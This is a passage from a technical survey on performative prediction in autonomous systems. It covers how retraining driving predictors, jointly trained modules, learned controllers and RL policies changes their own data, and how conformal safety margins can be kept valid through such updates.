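| Simple extrapolation of motion | 2.23–3.89 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Perfect forecasts gave the best driving with both planners, so accuracy matters. Among the learned predictors, however, the most accurate did not give the best driving, and how well a predictor worked depended on the planner. Excluding perfect forecasts, simple extrapolation tied for the best score when paired with the simple planner but came last with the other. Autobot's forecasts jumped the most from one moment to the next, and Bouzidi and colleagues think this forced the simple planner to keep changing its plan. A loss that scores each forecast separately does not penalise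 such jumps.

The small differences in this table are weak evidence. With the contingency planner, the full MotionTransformer collided in four scenes (8%) and the reduced version in one (2%). Detecting a difference of this size reliably would take about 200 scenes per predictor. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so the study could not measure how predictions affect other drivers.

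In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2026) found that lower displacement error went with worse driving across 9,059 scenarios, with correlations of about −0.34 to −0.42 between accuracy and the driving score. But they calculated each correlation across scenarios for a single predictor. Fast traffic probably produces both larger errors in metres and a better score for speed, so the result may reflect differences between scenes and does not show that making a predictor less accurate improves driving. They propose a score that rewards varied forecasts in critical scenes and accuracy elsewhere. Its correlation with driving was positive but weak, between 0.18 and 0.27.

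Measures closer to the driving task predict driving performance better. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for complete driving systems. Displacement error was a poor predictor of driving performance in simulation. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 for seven systems, although the figures they list give only −0.14. The NAVSIM benchmark score, which checks a planned path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 for eight systems. Of the four NAVSIM components they compared, progress was the best predictor, at 0.83, and avoiding collisions was the worst, at 0.45. One very cautious system came third on NAVSIM but fifth in the simulation, which penalises driving too slowly.

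### Training on the states the car reaches

A driving system can score well on NAVSIM and still fail at turns when it controls the car. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) collected 269 turns from three photorealistic simulators. Four leading systems produced successful plans for 86–95% of the turns in NAVSIM, where every plan starts on or near a path that a human drove. When the same systems drove the turns themselves, they passed only 9–68%, even under a more lenient rule. Inside junctions, one system's planned path strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of frames when it started from recorded positions, and in 12% when it started from positions the system had reached itself.

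They then retrained 5% of the parameters of a lane-keeping model. Training on driving logs raised its pass rate on one simulator from 19% to 51%. A further stage, in which a teacher labelled states the model itself had reached, raised it to 76%. The method resembles Ross and Bagnell's but trains a driving policy instead of a dynamics model. The samples from the model's own states account for only part of the gain, since leaving them out lowered the pass rates on the three simulators by 9, 14 and 15 percentage points.

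Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, give a cleaner comparison of training data. They trained two versions of a network that predicts the car's own path, the first only on recorded states and the second also on states produced by its own predictions. On the nuScenes dataset, both had a final displacement error of 7.17 metres and a collision rate of about 3% when they made a single six-second prediction. The difference appeared only when they predicted again every half second. The first version then collided in 3.95% of runs and left the road in 5.65%, while the second collided in 3.08% and left the road in 1.86%.

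Another of their experiments compared training with and without the gradient passing through the car's movement. When the gradient passes through, the network can lower its loss by changing an earlier prediction so that the car reaches a state that is easier to predict, which is the steering effect from the coin example. Networks trained this way had their lowest collision rate at the replanning interval used in training and did worse at others. Blocking the gradient made them work better when they replanned more often. Yadav and colleagues offer the easier states only as a possible explanation, but the result is a reason not to assume that a loss which includes steering will improve control.

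The surrounding vehicles in these tests replayed recordings. Yadav and Meisen earlier described part of their training traffic as reactive, but the later paper reports that these simulated vehicles mostly reproduced their recorded paths. The two papers give the same collision rates for this comparison, so the earlier result probably provides little evidence about training with drivers who react.

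### Choosing and checking the retraining loss

The simplest precaution is to log a control cost beside the prediction loss for every release. For the cart, this is the average of x². For a car, it might include hard braking, distance from the lane centre and near misses. A thousand independent frames are enough to estimate the cart's variance to within about 5%, so a rise from 1.62 to 2.27 would be noticeable. The test should use the same planner, replanning interval and computer as the vehicle, since each can change which module drives best.

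If the two measures disagree, engineers can change the loss to give more weight to errors that affect control more. One method runs the planner twice on each logged frame, once with the module's output and once with the true values, and penalises the difference between the two plans. Tran and colleagues describe a measure for object detection, called planning KL divergence, that works this way. An error about a parked car far behind the vehicle then adds almost nothing to the loss. They point out that such losses still use recorded data, so they do not correct for the states a new module will produce.

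Comparing plans also assumes that the controller's response to the true state is correct. In the scalar loop, that response is −kx, and the response to the module's estimate is −kx̂. The squared difference is k²(x − x̂)², which is minimized by the same θ as the ordinary loss, so retraining would still settle at θ = 0.781.

A loss based on the result of the command does better. Engineers who know how the cart moves can minimise the average of (x − kθs)², the squared distance from the line after the correction. On a log with state variance P, the best weight is

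θ = P / (k(P + 1)).

Starting from the stable point at k = 1.8, successive retrainings give θ = 0.434, 0.349 and 0.343, and the state variance falls from 3.56 to 1.69 and then 1.62. Retraining now settles on the best model for control. The new loss after deployment is exactly P − 1, and a small change in θ at this point leaves P almost unchanged, so omitting the steering effect from retraining makes no difference there. This result depends on the cart's corrections carrying no penalty and directly affecting only the next state. In other machines, a command that gives the best next state can make later states worse.

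The module also no longer outputs the best estimate of the cart's position, which is 0.618s, but 0.343s. Any other part of the machine that uses this output will therefore underestimate the cart's distance from the line. A team could avoid this by keeping an accurate estimate as a separate output.

A team without equations for the machine can find the important errors by introducing them in a simulator. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4° as it entered a junction, it failed between a fifth and a third of the turns it had previously passed. Moving it sideways by 5 centimetres caused only one failure in 176 runs. Correcting the heading of the planned path, typically by less than 2°, fixed about half of the failed turns they tested, whereas corrections of the same size in a random direction fixed almost none. These results suggest giving heading errors at junctions more weight in training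 than small position errors. The harmful direction of rotation differed between models, so a team would have to repeat the test after retraining.

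## Retraining several modules, or the controller, together

Most teams retrain several modules from the same drive logs and ship them in one release. Suppose a car has a distance estimator and a module that predicts whether pedestrians will step into the road. If the second module predicts more crossings, the car drives more slowly near pavements, which changes the images in the distance estimator's next log. If the distance estimator changes, the car brakes at different distances, which may change whether pedestrians who see it brake decide to cross. Each module's training data therefore depend on both modules.

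### Stability for several learners

The standard definition comes from Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*. Learner i has parameters θ_i, its own loss ℓ_i and its own distribution map D_i(θ), where θ = (θ_1, …, θ_n) lists the parameters of all the deployed models. A combination θ* is a **performatively stable equilibrium** if, for every i,

θ_i* = arg min over θ_i of E[ℓ_i(z; θ_i)], with z drawn from D_i(θ*).

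Each module is then the best fit to the data that the whole combination produces, so retraining all of them returns the same combination.

Narang and colleagues also study the Nash equilibrium, the counterpart of the performative optimum for competing learners, in which each learner accounts for its own model's effect on its own data. A team that owns every module in a car would instead want the lowest total loss, because a Nash equilibrium leaves out the harm that one module does to another module's data. How much the total loss at either equilibrium exceeds this minimum is an open question.

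The convergence condition extends the single-learner theorem. Let ε_i be the most that module i's data can move per unit change in the combined vector θ, and let ρ_i = ε_iβ_i/γ_i, where β_i and γ_i are the smoothness and strong convexity of its loss. If all modules refit on data from the same release, joint retraining converges to a single equilibrium provided that

√(ρ_1² + … + ρ_n²) < 1.

The proof adds one step to the single-learner argument. Suppose two deployed combinations are a distance d apart. By the single-learner argument, the two refitted versions of module i are at most ρ_i·d apart. The distance between the refitted combinations is the square root of the sum of the modules' squared distances, so it is at most √(ρ_1² + … + ρ_n²) times d.

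Testing module i with the others frozen measures only how its data respond to its own parameters. The sensitivity ε_i also covers their response to every other module. The condition can fail even if each ρ_i is well below 1. With ρ_i = 0.4 for every module, the root sum of squares is 0.98 for six modules but 1.06 for seven.

As with the single-learner condition, a system can violate this one and still converge. For example, if seven modules each respond only to themselves, with a coefficient of 0.4, every retraining shrinks each error to 40% of its previous size. The condition gives the same result for this case as for seven modules that strongly affect one another.

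### Two modules that pass every test alone

An invented example shows what testing one module at a time can miss. Two modules have one parameter each, and retraining after deploying the pair (θ_1, θ_2) returns

G_1 = a_1 + 1.5θ_2 and G_2 = a_2 + 0.8θ_1.

Module 1 responds to module 2 with a coefficient of 1.5, module 2 responds to module 1 with a coefficient of 0.8, and neither responds to itself. If engineers freeze either module and retrain the other, the retrained module settles after one round. Both modules therefore have a slope of zero in the single-module test, the best possible result.

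When both retrain in every round, their distances from the stable pair, e_1 and e_2, become 1.5e_2 and 0.8e_1 in the next round. After two rounds, each distance has been multiplied by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so the errors grow by an average factor of √1.2 ≈ 1.095 per round. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of responses in the slope test for several parameters. The single-module tests measure only the diagonal entries of that matrix, which are both zero.

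Retraining the modules in turn does not help. If module 1 refits first, its distance becomes 1.5e_2. Module 2 then refits on data from the new module 1, and its distance becomes 0.8 × 1.5e_2 = 1.2e_2. Each sweep through the two modules multiplies the error by 1.2. Two rounds of joint retraining produce the same growth but take twice as many refits.

If module 1 responds with −1.5 instead of 1.5, the distances still grow by a factor of 1.095 per round, but the pair spirals outwards around the stable point. The table shows both cases, with each module starting at a distance of 1. Each cell gives the distances of module 1 and module 2.

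| Round | Same sign, full refit | Same sign, halfway | One sign reversed, full refit | One sign reversed, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50, 0.80 | 1.25, 0.90 | −1.50, 0.80 | −0.25, 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.20, 1.20 | 1.30, 0.95 | −1.20, −1.20 | −0.80, 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.80, 0.96 | 1.36, 1.00 | 1.80, −0.96 | −0.66, −0.15 |
| 4 | 1.44, 1.44 | 1.43, 1.04 | 1.44, 1.44 | −0.22, −0.34 |
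| Long-run factor per round | 1.095 | 1.05 | 1.095 | 0.74 |

Moving only halfway to each new fit makes the spiral converge. A step of size η gives a factor of √((1 − η)² + 1.2η²), which is below 1 for any positive η below about 0.91. With equal signs the factor is 1 + 0.095η, which is above 1 for every step size, so smaller steps only slow the divergence, as they do for a single module.

Two other procedures help more in the same-sign case. Adding a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to both modules lowers the factor to 1.095/(1 + δ), so δ = 0.5 gives 0.73, but it biases the predictions. Refitting on all past logs with equal weight makes the growth extremely slow but does not stop it. The distance after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^0.095, so it doubles only when the number of rounds grows by a factor of about 1,400.

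Engineers can use two experiments to check whether joint retraining will converge. First they change module 1, refit module 2, and measure the change in module 2 per unit change in module 1. Then they repeat the experiment with the modules swapped. If neither module's refit depends on its own current setting, joint retraining converges exactly when the product of the two measured ratios is between −1 and 1.

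The condition of Narang and colleagues is stricter. With squared loss, it gives √(1.5² + 0.8²) = 1.7 for this pair. This number depends on the units of each module's parameter, although convergence does not. Even in the most favourable units, the condition requires the product of the coefficients to be below ½ in absolute value. A pair with coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5 has a product of 0.75, so it converges but does not satisfy the condition in any units.

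### Estimating the joint condition from logs

Engineers who do not know the distribution maps have no direct way to find β_i and ε_i. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, replace the product of the two with a single measurable number, ε̂_i. It is the most that the average gradient of module i's loss changes per unit change in the deployed combination. Retraining converges if

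α > √(ε̂_1² + … + ε̂_n²),

where α is a joint measure of the curvature of the losses. Their algorithm estimates each ε̂_i during retraining and adjusts the losses so that α is large enough. In three simulated games, including price competition between ride-share platforms, it reached lower losses and converged faster than five earlier methods.

This is a practical improvement, because comparing average gradients takes far less data than estimating an earth mover's distance between sets of images. But the theorem needs a bound that holds for every combination retraining will visit, and the largest ratio observed so far may be smaller than that bound. The word "arbitrary" in the title also seems too broad. If a planner brakes at a fixed cutoff, a tiny change in a module can make the gradient jump, and then no finite ε̂_i exists.

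In the two-module example, half the squared error has α = 1, and the right-hand side is again 1.7. To satisfy the condition, engineers would have to add 0.7 to the curvature, although adding anything more than 0.095 makes retraining converge. If the extra curvature comes from a penalty on large parameters, the unnecessary part adds bias.

Sampling noise also passes between modules. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, prove that when all learners refit on finite logs, their errors are approximately normal, with a covariance that accumulates over earlier rounds. They assume the same joint condition as Narang and colleagues. Two modules that each respond to the other with a coefficient of 0.6 satisfy this condition, with a value of 0.85. If the noise in their logs is independent, each module's variance settles at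 1/(1 − 0.6²) = 1.56 times the variance from its latest log, so the usual standard error is a fifth too small. A team that tested each module alone would find a slope of zero and make no correction.

### Chaos among many learners

Modules from different companies can also affect one another's data. If many cars predict that the left lane will be free and move into it, the lane fills up. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study feedback like this, where the outcome moves against the predictions. Several learners predict the same outcome from the same features, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. The outcome is a fixed linear function of the features plus noise, minus λ_i times the prediction of each learner i. The sum of the λ_i is the collective influence L.

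In each round, every learner makes one update to its weights instead of refitting fully. It multiplies each weight by exp(−η × gradient), where η is the learning rate, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In this model the stable equilibrium is unique and has the lowest total loss, so the only question is whether the learners reach it.

Learners that retrain together converge if their learning rates are small enough for their given influences, apart from some degenerate cases. But for any fixed learning rate, however small, the process can become chaotic once the learners' collective influence passes some level. Piliouras and Yu prove this for two features and learners that share a learning rate. Their definition of chaos, due to Li and Yorke, requires an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. A single learner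 with enough influence can also produce chaos.

Their simulation has a simple formula. The two features have variances of 3 and 7, all learners start from the same model, and p is the weight on the first feature:

p_next = p / (p + (1 − p)·exp(20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7))).

The equilibrium is p = 0.7. Differentiating the formula there gives a slope of 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), so learners near the equilibrium return to it only if η(1 + L) is below 0.476. With η = 0.05, eight learners with an influence of 1 each are stable and nine are not. At L = 14, the setting in which Piliouras and Yu report chaos, a start at 0.2 gives

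0.20, 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34, 0.99, 0.59, …

The chaotic behaviour persisted when the learners estimated their gradients from finite samples.

In this model, a step size that is safe with eight learners becomes unsafe for all of them when a ninth joins, and examining any one learner's procedure would not reveal this. A manufacturer's retraining may therefore be stable for years and then begin to oscillate when other manufacturers deploy similar predictors. The model is very simple, though, and real traffic would probably not respond to all the predictions in the same linear way.

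### Stable mixtures of combinations

Randomising between versions removes the need for any joint condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* extends the regret argument to several learners. If each learner runs a no-regret algorithm on its own data and the loss is bounded, a uniform random choice among the T combinations deployed over T rounds is approximately stable. On average over the random data, no learner could lower its expected loss by more than its average regret by switching to one fixed model while the others carried on as before. The argument applies to each learner separately, so it holds for any number of learners and any strength of feedback.

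The random choice is among whole combinations of module versions. If the team draws round 37, every module must be the version from round 37. Drawing each module's version independently gives combinations that may never have run together, and the theorem does not cover them.

Such pairings can be dangerous. Suppose the distance estimator in one release reads 10% too long, and a learned braking module has adapted by braking 10% early. In another release, the estimator reads 10% too short and the braking module brakes 10% late. Cars with either release stop in about the right place. A car with the first estimator and the second braking module overestimates the distance and also brakes late. This could happen in an ordinary staged rollout if the estimator reaches some cars a week before the braking module does. To stay within the guarantee, a team would have to install the modules as matched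 sets and treat every other pairing as untested.

The guarantee also covers only one learner switching at a time, so the mixture can count as stable even if two modules would both do better by changing together.

### When the controller is learned too

A learned controller can enter the loop as one more learner, but it has a different kind of loss. Its cost accumulates over a whole run, and the commands at one moment affect every later state. The surroundings may also respond to the way it drives. Cai and colleagues model this for a linear system,

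x_{t+1} = A_t x_t + B u_t + w_t,

where x_t is the state, u_t the command and w_t a random disturbance. The controller adds two terms. The first, −Kx_t, is ordinary feedback with a fixed gain K. The second is a weighted sum of the last H disturbances, and retraining changes only its weights, M. The matrix A_t varies randomly around a fixed average, and the distribution of its deviations at time t depends on M, with sensitivity ε_t. A performatively stable controller has the lowest expected total cost for the dynamics that it brings about.

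Retraining the controller converges to a unique stable one if

Σ ε_t · (ν_{t+1} + … + ν_T) < μ,

where the sum runs over the time steps t from 0 to T − 1. Here μ is the strong convexity of the total cost in M, and ν_i measures how strongly a change in the dynamics can affect the cost at step i. The condition has the same form as εβ < γ for a predictor, with one sensitivity for each time step. A response at the start of a run counts most, because it alters every state that follows.

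What this requires depends on whether the system is stable. For strongly stable dynamics, old disturbances die out, and it is enough for the sum of the ε_t to be below a fixed threshold when the run is long. If all the steps have the same sensitivity, it must then shrink roughly as 1/T. For unstable dynamics, by which the paper means that the norm of A_t is always at least some ζ above 1, the condition can hold only if

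ε_t < c(T − H + 1) / (ζ^(T−t) − 1)

for some constant c. With ζ = 1.1 and a run of 100 steps, the limit at the first step is about 138,000 times smaller than at the last. This is a requirement for the theorem to apply, and a stable controller may exist without it.

Cai and colleagues tested the effect of timing in a simulated portfolio of 10 stocks over 60 trading days, arranging one set of sensitivities in ascending, descending or random order. With stable dynamics, training converged for all three orders, but with unstable dynamics it converged only for the ascending order, which puts the smallest sensitivities first. Their training method takes one gradient step after each run. Under the convergence condition, the average squared distance between the trained controller and the stable one falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of runs.

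Two assumptions limit the use of this result for a vehicle. The average of A_t is fixed, so the controller can change how much the surroundings vary but not their average behavior. This excludes pedestrians who generally give way to a more aggressive car. The training method also has to observe A_t at every step to calculate the disturbance, and engineers rarely know other people's dynamics that well, though they may know the car's.

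### Policies that change their environment

Reinforcement learning drops the assumption of linear dynamics. It describes the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states and a reward for each action in each state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected total reward, where each step's reward counts κ times as much as the previous step's.

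In *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022), the rewards and transition probabilities both depend on the deployed policy. A performatively stable policy produces an environment in which no other policy has a higher value. A performatively optimal policy has the highest value when each policy is evaluated in the environment it produces.

Stable and optimal policies can differ even with one state and two actions. Let θ be the probability that the policy chooses action a. The reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b, with ε between 0 and ¼. Action b earns more whenever θ > 0, so the only stable policy always chooses b, which earns ½ per step. A policy that chooses a a quarter of the time earns ½ + ε/8 on average, because using a raises the reward for b. With ε = 0.2, this is 0.525. But in that policy's log, b earns 0.55 and a earns 0.45, so retraining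 on the log would drop a and reduce the reward to 0.5.

Mandal and colleagues prove that if rewards and transitions have finite sensitivities ε_r and ε_p, the linear-programming form of the problem always has a stable solution. To make retraining converge, they subtract a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖² from the total reward, where d lists the expected discounted number of visits to each pair of state and action. The theorem requires

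λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − κ)⁴,

where S is the number of states. This is a very large number even for a tiny problem. With 10 states, κ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and no effect on transitions, λ must exceed about 76,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward is at most 10, but with two actions per state the penalty is at least 190,000. The learner would then spread its visits as evenly as it could and almost ignore the reward. Much smaller penalties may work in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

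The log has no data on states that the deployed policy avoids, so the finite-sample theorem needs an extra assumption about coverage. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanovic, 2024) extends the approach to infinitely many states by replacing the number of states in the bounds with the number of features that describe them. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) shows that the approach can still reach an approximately stable policy when an attacker corrupts a fraction of the training data, with an error proportional to the square root of that fraction.

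These methods all aim for stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time method for finding optimal policies. Its objective is not concave, but it includes a bonus for choosing actions at random. The paper proves that if this bonus is large enough relative to the environment's response, a policy is optimal overall when no small change improves it, counting the change's effect on the environment. The algorithm estimates that effect by comparing the values of slightly altered policies, so it does not need a model of how the environment responds.

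The conditions would be awkward for a vehicle. Each estimate requires trial policies, and a large bonus favours a controller that acts partly at random. The proof also assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency, so if one of the states is a collision, every policy considered would have to crash at least that often.

### Local and global stability

Randomising over versions of a predictor gives stability under any feedback, but Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this fails for policies. A competing policy would visit different states from the deployed one, and which states depends on the environment, whereas a competing predictor would make its predictions on the same data points as the deployed one.

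The paper therefore distinguishes two kinds of stability for a mixture of policies, from which the team draws one at the start of each run. **Global stability** means that no single fixed policy would have a higher average value in the environments the mixture produces. **Local stability** is a weaker condition that scores a competing policy by how much better its actions would be in each state, but weights the states by how often the deployed policies visit them.

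A small case of Mandal's counterexample shows the difference. A robot must pass two stages, choosing action 1 or action 2 at each. In environment A, action 1 always succeeds and action 2 always ends the run. In environment B, the effects are reversed. The robot earns a reward only if it passes both stages, and each policy produces the environment in which it does worse.

A robot could pick with equal probability between two policies that choose almost evenly, one leaning slightly towards action 1 and the other towards action 2. Each policy produces the environment in which its favoured action fails, so A and B occur equally often, and the robot passes both stages in about a quarter of the runs. At either stage, each action is right half the time, so neither looks better and the mixture is locally stable. But a robot that always chose action 1 would pass both stages whenever the environment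 was A, which is half the time. Mandal proves that no mixture in this example is globally stable.

Local stability, on the other hand, needs no assumption about how the environment responds. The learner keeps separate action probabilities for each state and shifts them towards actions that did well, in proportion to how often it visited the state. After T deployments, with A actions per state, the local gap of the uniform mixture is at most

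√(S ln A / (2T)) / (1 − κ)².

With 100 states, five actions and κ = 0.9, reducing this bound to a tenth of the largest possible value takes about 800,000 deployments, which restricts the procedure to simulators.

Approximate global stability is possible if the environment cannot change much. If the transition probabilities for every policy stay within an L₁ distance ε_P of a fixed reference, a similar algorithm brings the global gap down to at most κε_P/(1 − κ)³. Mandal overstates the result by calling this gap unavoidable. The lower bound of κε_P/(8(1 − κ)) applies only to learners that have collected fewer than about K/(24ε_P²) runs, where K is the number of actions. The lower bound that holds for any amount of data is proportional to ε_P². With κ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.1, the algorithm guarantees only that the gap is at most 90, although total reward never exceeds 10. The two lower bounds are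 0.11 and 0.005, so the achievable gap could lie almost anywhere in the possible range.

The same split between local and global stability appears when several policies learn at once. If every learner runs the local algorithm independently, the mixture of their joint policies is locally stable, however the environment responds. The mixture can fail to be globally stable even in an environment that never changes, because a second player's actions can determine which of the robot's actions is safe. Mandal recovers global stability, again up to a floor, for Markov potential games, in which any change to one player's policy changes that player's value and a shared score by the same amount. Modules that one team trains on a single common reward form such a game, but cars from competing manufacturers generally do not.

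## Keeping a safety guarantee through retraining

A planner that relies on a learned module usually leaves a margin for the module's errors, such as an extra half metre around every predicted path. Engineers calculate this margin from test runs. Retraining the module changes how the machine moves, so the errors may no longer be the same size as in the test runs. Stability and a low average loss don't prevent this problem, because neither limits how often the error in a single run exceeds the margin.

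### Setting a margin with conformal prediction

**Conformal prediction** is a statistical method for choosing a margin that covers a module's error with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers record the largest error in each of 99 runs that they did not use for training, and take the 90th smallest of these errors as the margin. If the next run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the margin. This holds for any distribution of errors and any module, although an inaccurate module gets a wide margin.

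Engineers calculate one error, called a score, for each run because the frames within a run depend on one another. For n runs and a permitted miss rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have recorded, and an unlucky set gives a margin that is too small. For a safety case, they would want to know with confidence 1 − δ that the margin they have calculated covers at least 1 − α of future runs. One way to get this is to replace α with the stricter miss rate

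α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 runs, the stricter rate is 0.061, so the margin is the 939th smallest score instead of the 901st. This formula needs at least 150 runs. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses an exact binomial calculation that needs only 29 runs, although the margin is then the largest of the 29 scores.

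### Why deployment breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument requires the new run to be interchangeable with the recorded ones. In a control loop, the margin is an input to the planner, so a different margin changes the path and the errors along it. The four-legged robot from the first section had this problem, because a wider margin changed the angles from which it saw the chairs.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives an example in which adding the margin makes a safe machine unsafe. The machine must keep its position x at or above 0. According to its learned model, a command u moves it at speed u, but its true speed is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong. During calibration the controller always sends the command −0.3, which pushes the machine upwards, and every two-second run is safe. The gap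 between predicted and true speed stays below 1.34 in 90% of these runs.

Engineers then build a controller that allows for an error of 1.34. It sends commands of at least 1.34 − 0.5x, which should push the machine up. The machine moves down instead and leaves the safe range in every run. The model's error is above 2.5 at the start of each run, so the margin covers none of the runs. A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but the example shows that a correctly calculated margin can have zero coverage after a single update.

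### Enlarging the margin before each update

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* describes a way to carry the guarantee from one plan to the next. A robot plans its path near another agent, such as a pedestrian. A fixed predictor gives the agent's expected path, and the score of a run is the largest distance between the expected and the actual path. The planner keeps the robot clear of every point within a radius r of the expected path. Each episode has four steps:

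1. Run the current plan many times and record the scores.
2. Calculate q, the conformal margin for the current plan.
3. Choose the next radius, which must exceed q by enough to cover the agent's reaction to the new plan.
4. Calculate the new plan with this radius and deploy it.

The third step needs a limit on the agent's reaction. Let ‖π − π′‖ be the largest difference between the commands of two plans at any moment. If the agent responds smoothly, there is a number β_T such that switching plans moves its path by at most β_T‖π − π′‖, with all random influences held equal. The score cannot rise by more than the path moves, so it is enough that

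r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + β_T‖π(r_{j+1}) − π(r_j)‖,

where j numbers the episodes and π(r) is the plan for radius r.

The new radius appears on both sides, because the plan depends on it. Engineers can search for the smallest radius that works, but they have to calculate a new plan for every radius they try. A cheaper method assumes that the plan changes by at most L_U per unit of radius. With κ = β_T·L_U, the condition becomes

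r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ|r_{j+1} − r_j|.

The number κ is the closed-loop gain, which limits how many metres the agent's path can move when the radius changes by one metre. (It is not the discount factor of the earlier sections, nor the loop gain m of the scalar loop.) If κ is below 1, the smallest radius that meets the condition is

r_{j+1} = (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ) when q_j ≤ r_j, and

r_{j+1} = (q_j − κr_j)/(1 − κ) when q_j > r_j.

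With κ = 0.5 and a current radius of 2 metres, the radius shrinks only to 1.33 metres if the runs give q = 1, and grows to 3 metres if they give q = 2.5. The formula for growth fails when κ is 1 or more, because each extra metre of radius may then move the agent by another metre or more.

With confidence 1 − δ, the new radius then covers at least a fraction 1 − α of runs under the new plan. If the planner can find a path that stays outside this radius, the robot avoids collisions in at least that fraction of runs.

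### When the radius settles

Let Q(r) be the radius that would cover exactly the target share of runs when the planner uses radius r. The procedure should settle at a stable point for the margin, a radius r* with Q(r*) = r*. The paper proves that, apart from sampling error, each update multiplies the distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). The convergence theorem requires κ < 1/3 because this factor is otherwise not below 1.

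The limit of 1/3 seems stricter than necessary. Suppose there are enough runs to determine Q(r) exactly. If the radius is below r*, the update raises it to r* or higher. It then stays at or above r*, and each update multiplies its excess over r* by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is less than 1 for every κ below 1. With κ = 0.6, a radius 0.5 metres below r* might rise to 1.5 metres above it, but the excess would then shrink by at least a quarter with each update. Bounded sampling errors would leave the radius within a bounded distance of r*.

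### Tests of the correction

The paper's first test simulates a car and a pedestrian who moves away when the car comes near. The team deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor. They ran each plan 1,000 times per episode with a coverage target of 90%. With the correction, the radius shrank from a large starting value and settled near 0.78, and coverage stayed at the target. When the team instead set the next radius to q, coverage was near zero in the early episodes and recovered only after the radius had stabilised. The large starting radius had probably kept the car so far away that the pedestrian hardly reacted, which made q too small for a car that came closer. Two rules that relied on an early estimate gave radii of about 0.54 and also lost nearly all coverage.

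Coverage can be lost without a collision. This pedestrian leaves the predicted region by stepping away from the car, which is harmless.

The second test puts one quadcopter among five others, with 200 runs per episode. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one update and to about 1.02 after five, and the quadcopter made better progress towards its goal. The team set κ = 0.6, outside the range covered by their convergence theorem. The quadcopter avoided every collision under all four rules in the comparison, including those without the correction. The team attributes this to the other quadcopters, which had themselves learned to avoid collisions. The test therefore does not show that the correction prevents accidents, though it does show that the correction need not make the robot overcautious.

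The quadcopter guarantee is also weaker than the paper claims. The paper calculates a separate margin for each of the five neighbours and uses the largest, which it describes as covering all five simultaneously. But if each neighbour may leave its region in 10% of runs, at least one could do so in up to half of them. Scoring each run by the largest error among the five would make the guarantee cover them all simultaneously. Measured coverage did stay above 90%.

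In their later paper, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues apply the same update to controllers that react to the current state, and include a margin for errors in a learned model of the machine's motion. They test it in a simulated maze of 17 obstacles with κ = 0.3, which is within the range the proof covers.

| Rule | Runs with model error inside the margin | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 66.8% | 100% |
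| Recalibrate every episode, no correction | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrate with the correction | 99.8% | 100% |

Only the corrected rule met the 90% target, and it far exceeded it, partly because the sample was small. With 200 runs and δ = 0.05, the stricter miss rate is 1.3%, so even an uncorrected margin is set to cover almost 99% of the current controller's runs. On an inverted pendulum, calibrating once worked well. All these tests are simulations, and where collision counts were reported, there were no collisions that the correction could have prevented.

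### Retraining the module as well as the margin

Both papers keep the learned model fixed and update only the margin. A team that retrains a path predictor can extend the argument if the predictor makes its forecast before the run starts. The team sets aside some runs under the old plan, scores them again with the new predictor, and calculates a margin q′ from these scores. The condition becomes

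r_new ≥ q′ + β_T‖π_new − π_old‖,

where the difference between the plans now includes the effect of the new forecast. The team must not train on the runs it sets aside, or the scores will be too low. If the module makes its forecasts from camera images during the run, they will also change with the robot's path, and the bound has to include that change.

### Finding the sensitivity constants

The guarantee holds only if β_T and L_U are valid upper bounds, and the general formula for β_T gives a bound that grows exponentially with the length of the run. For the simulated car and pedestrian, the formula gives about 190, even if they never come closer than 0.8. This would allow a change of 1 in the car's velocity to move the pedestrian by 190 units in five seconds, but the simulated reaction could separate two of the pedestrian's paths by only about 6. With β_T = 190, κ would be below 1 only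 if the plan changed by less than 0.0053 per unit of radius.

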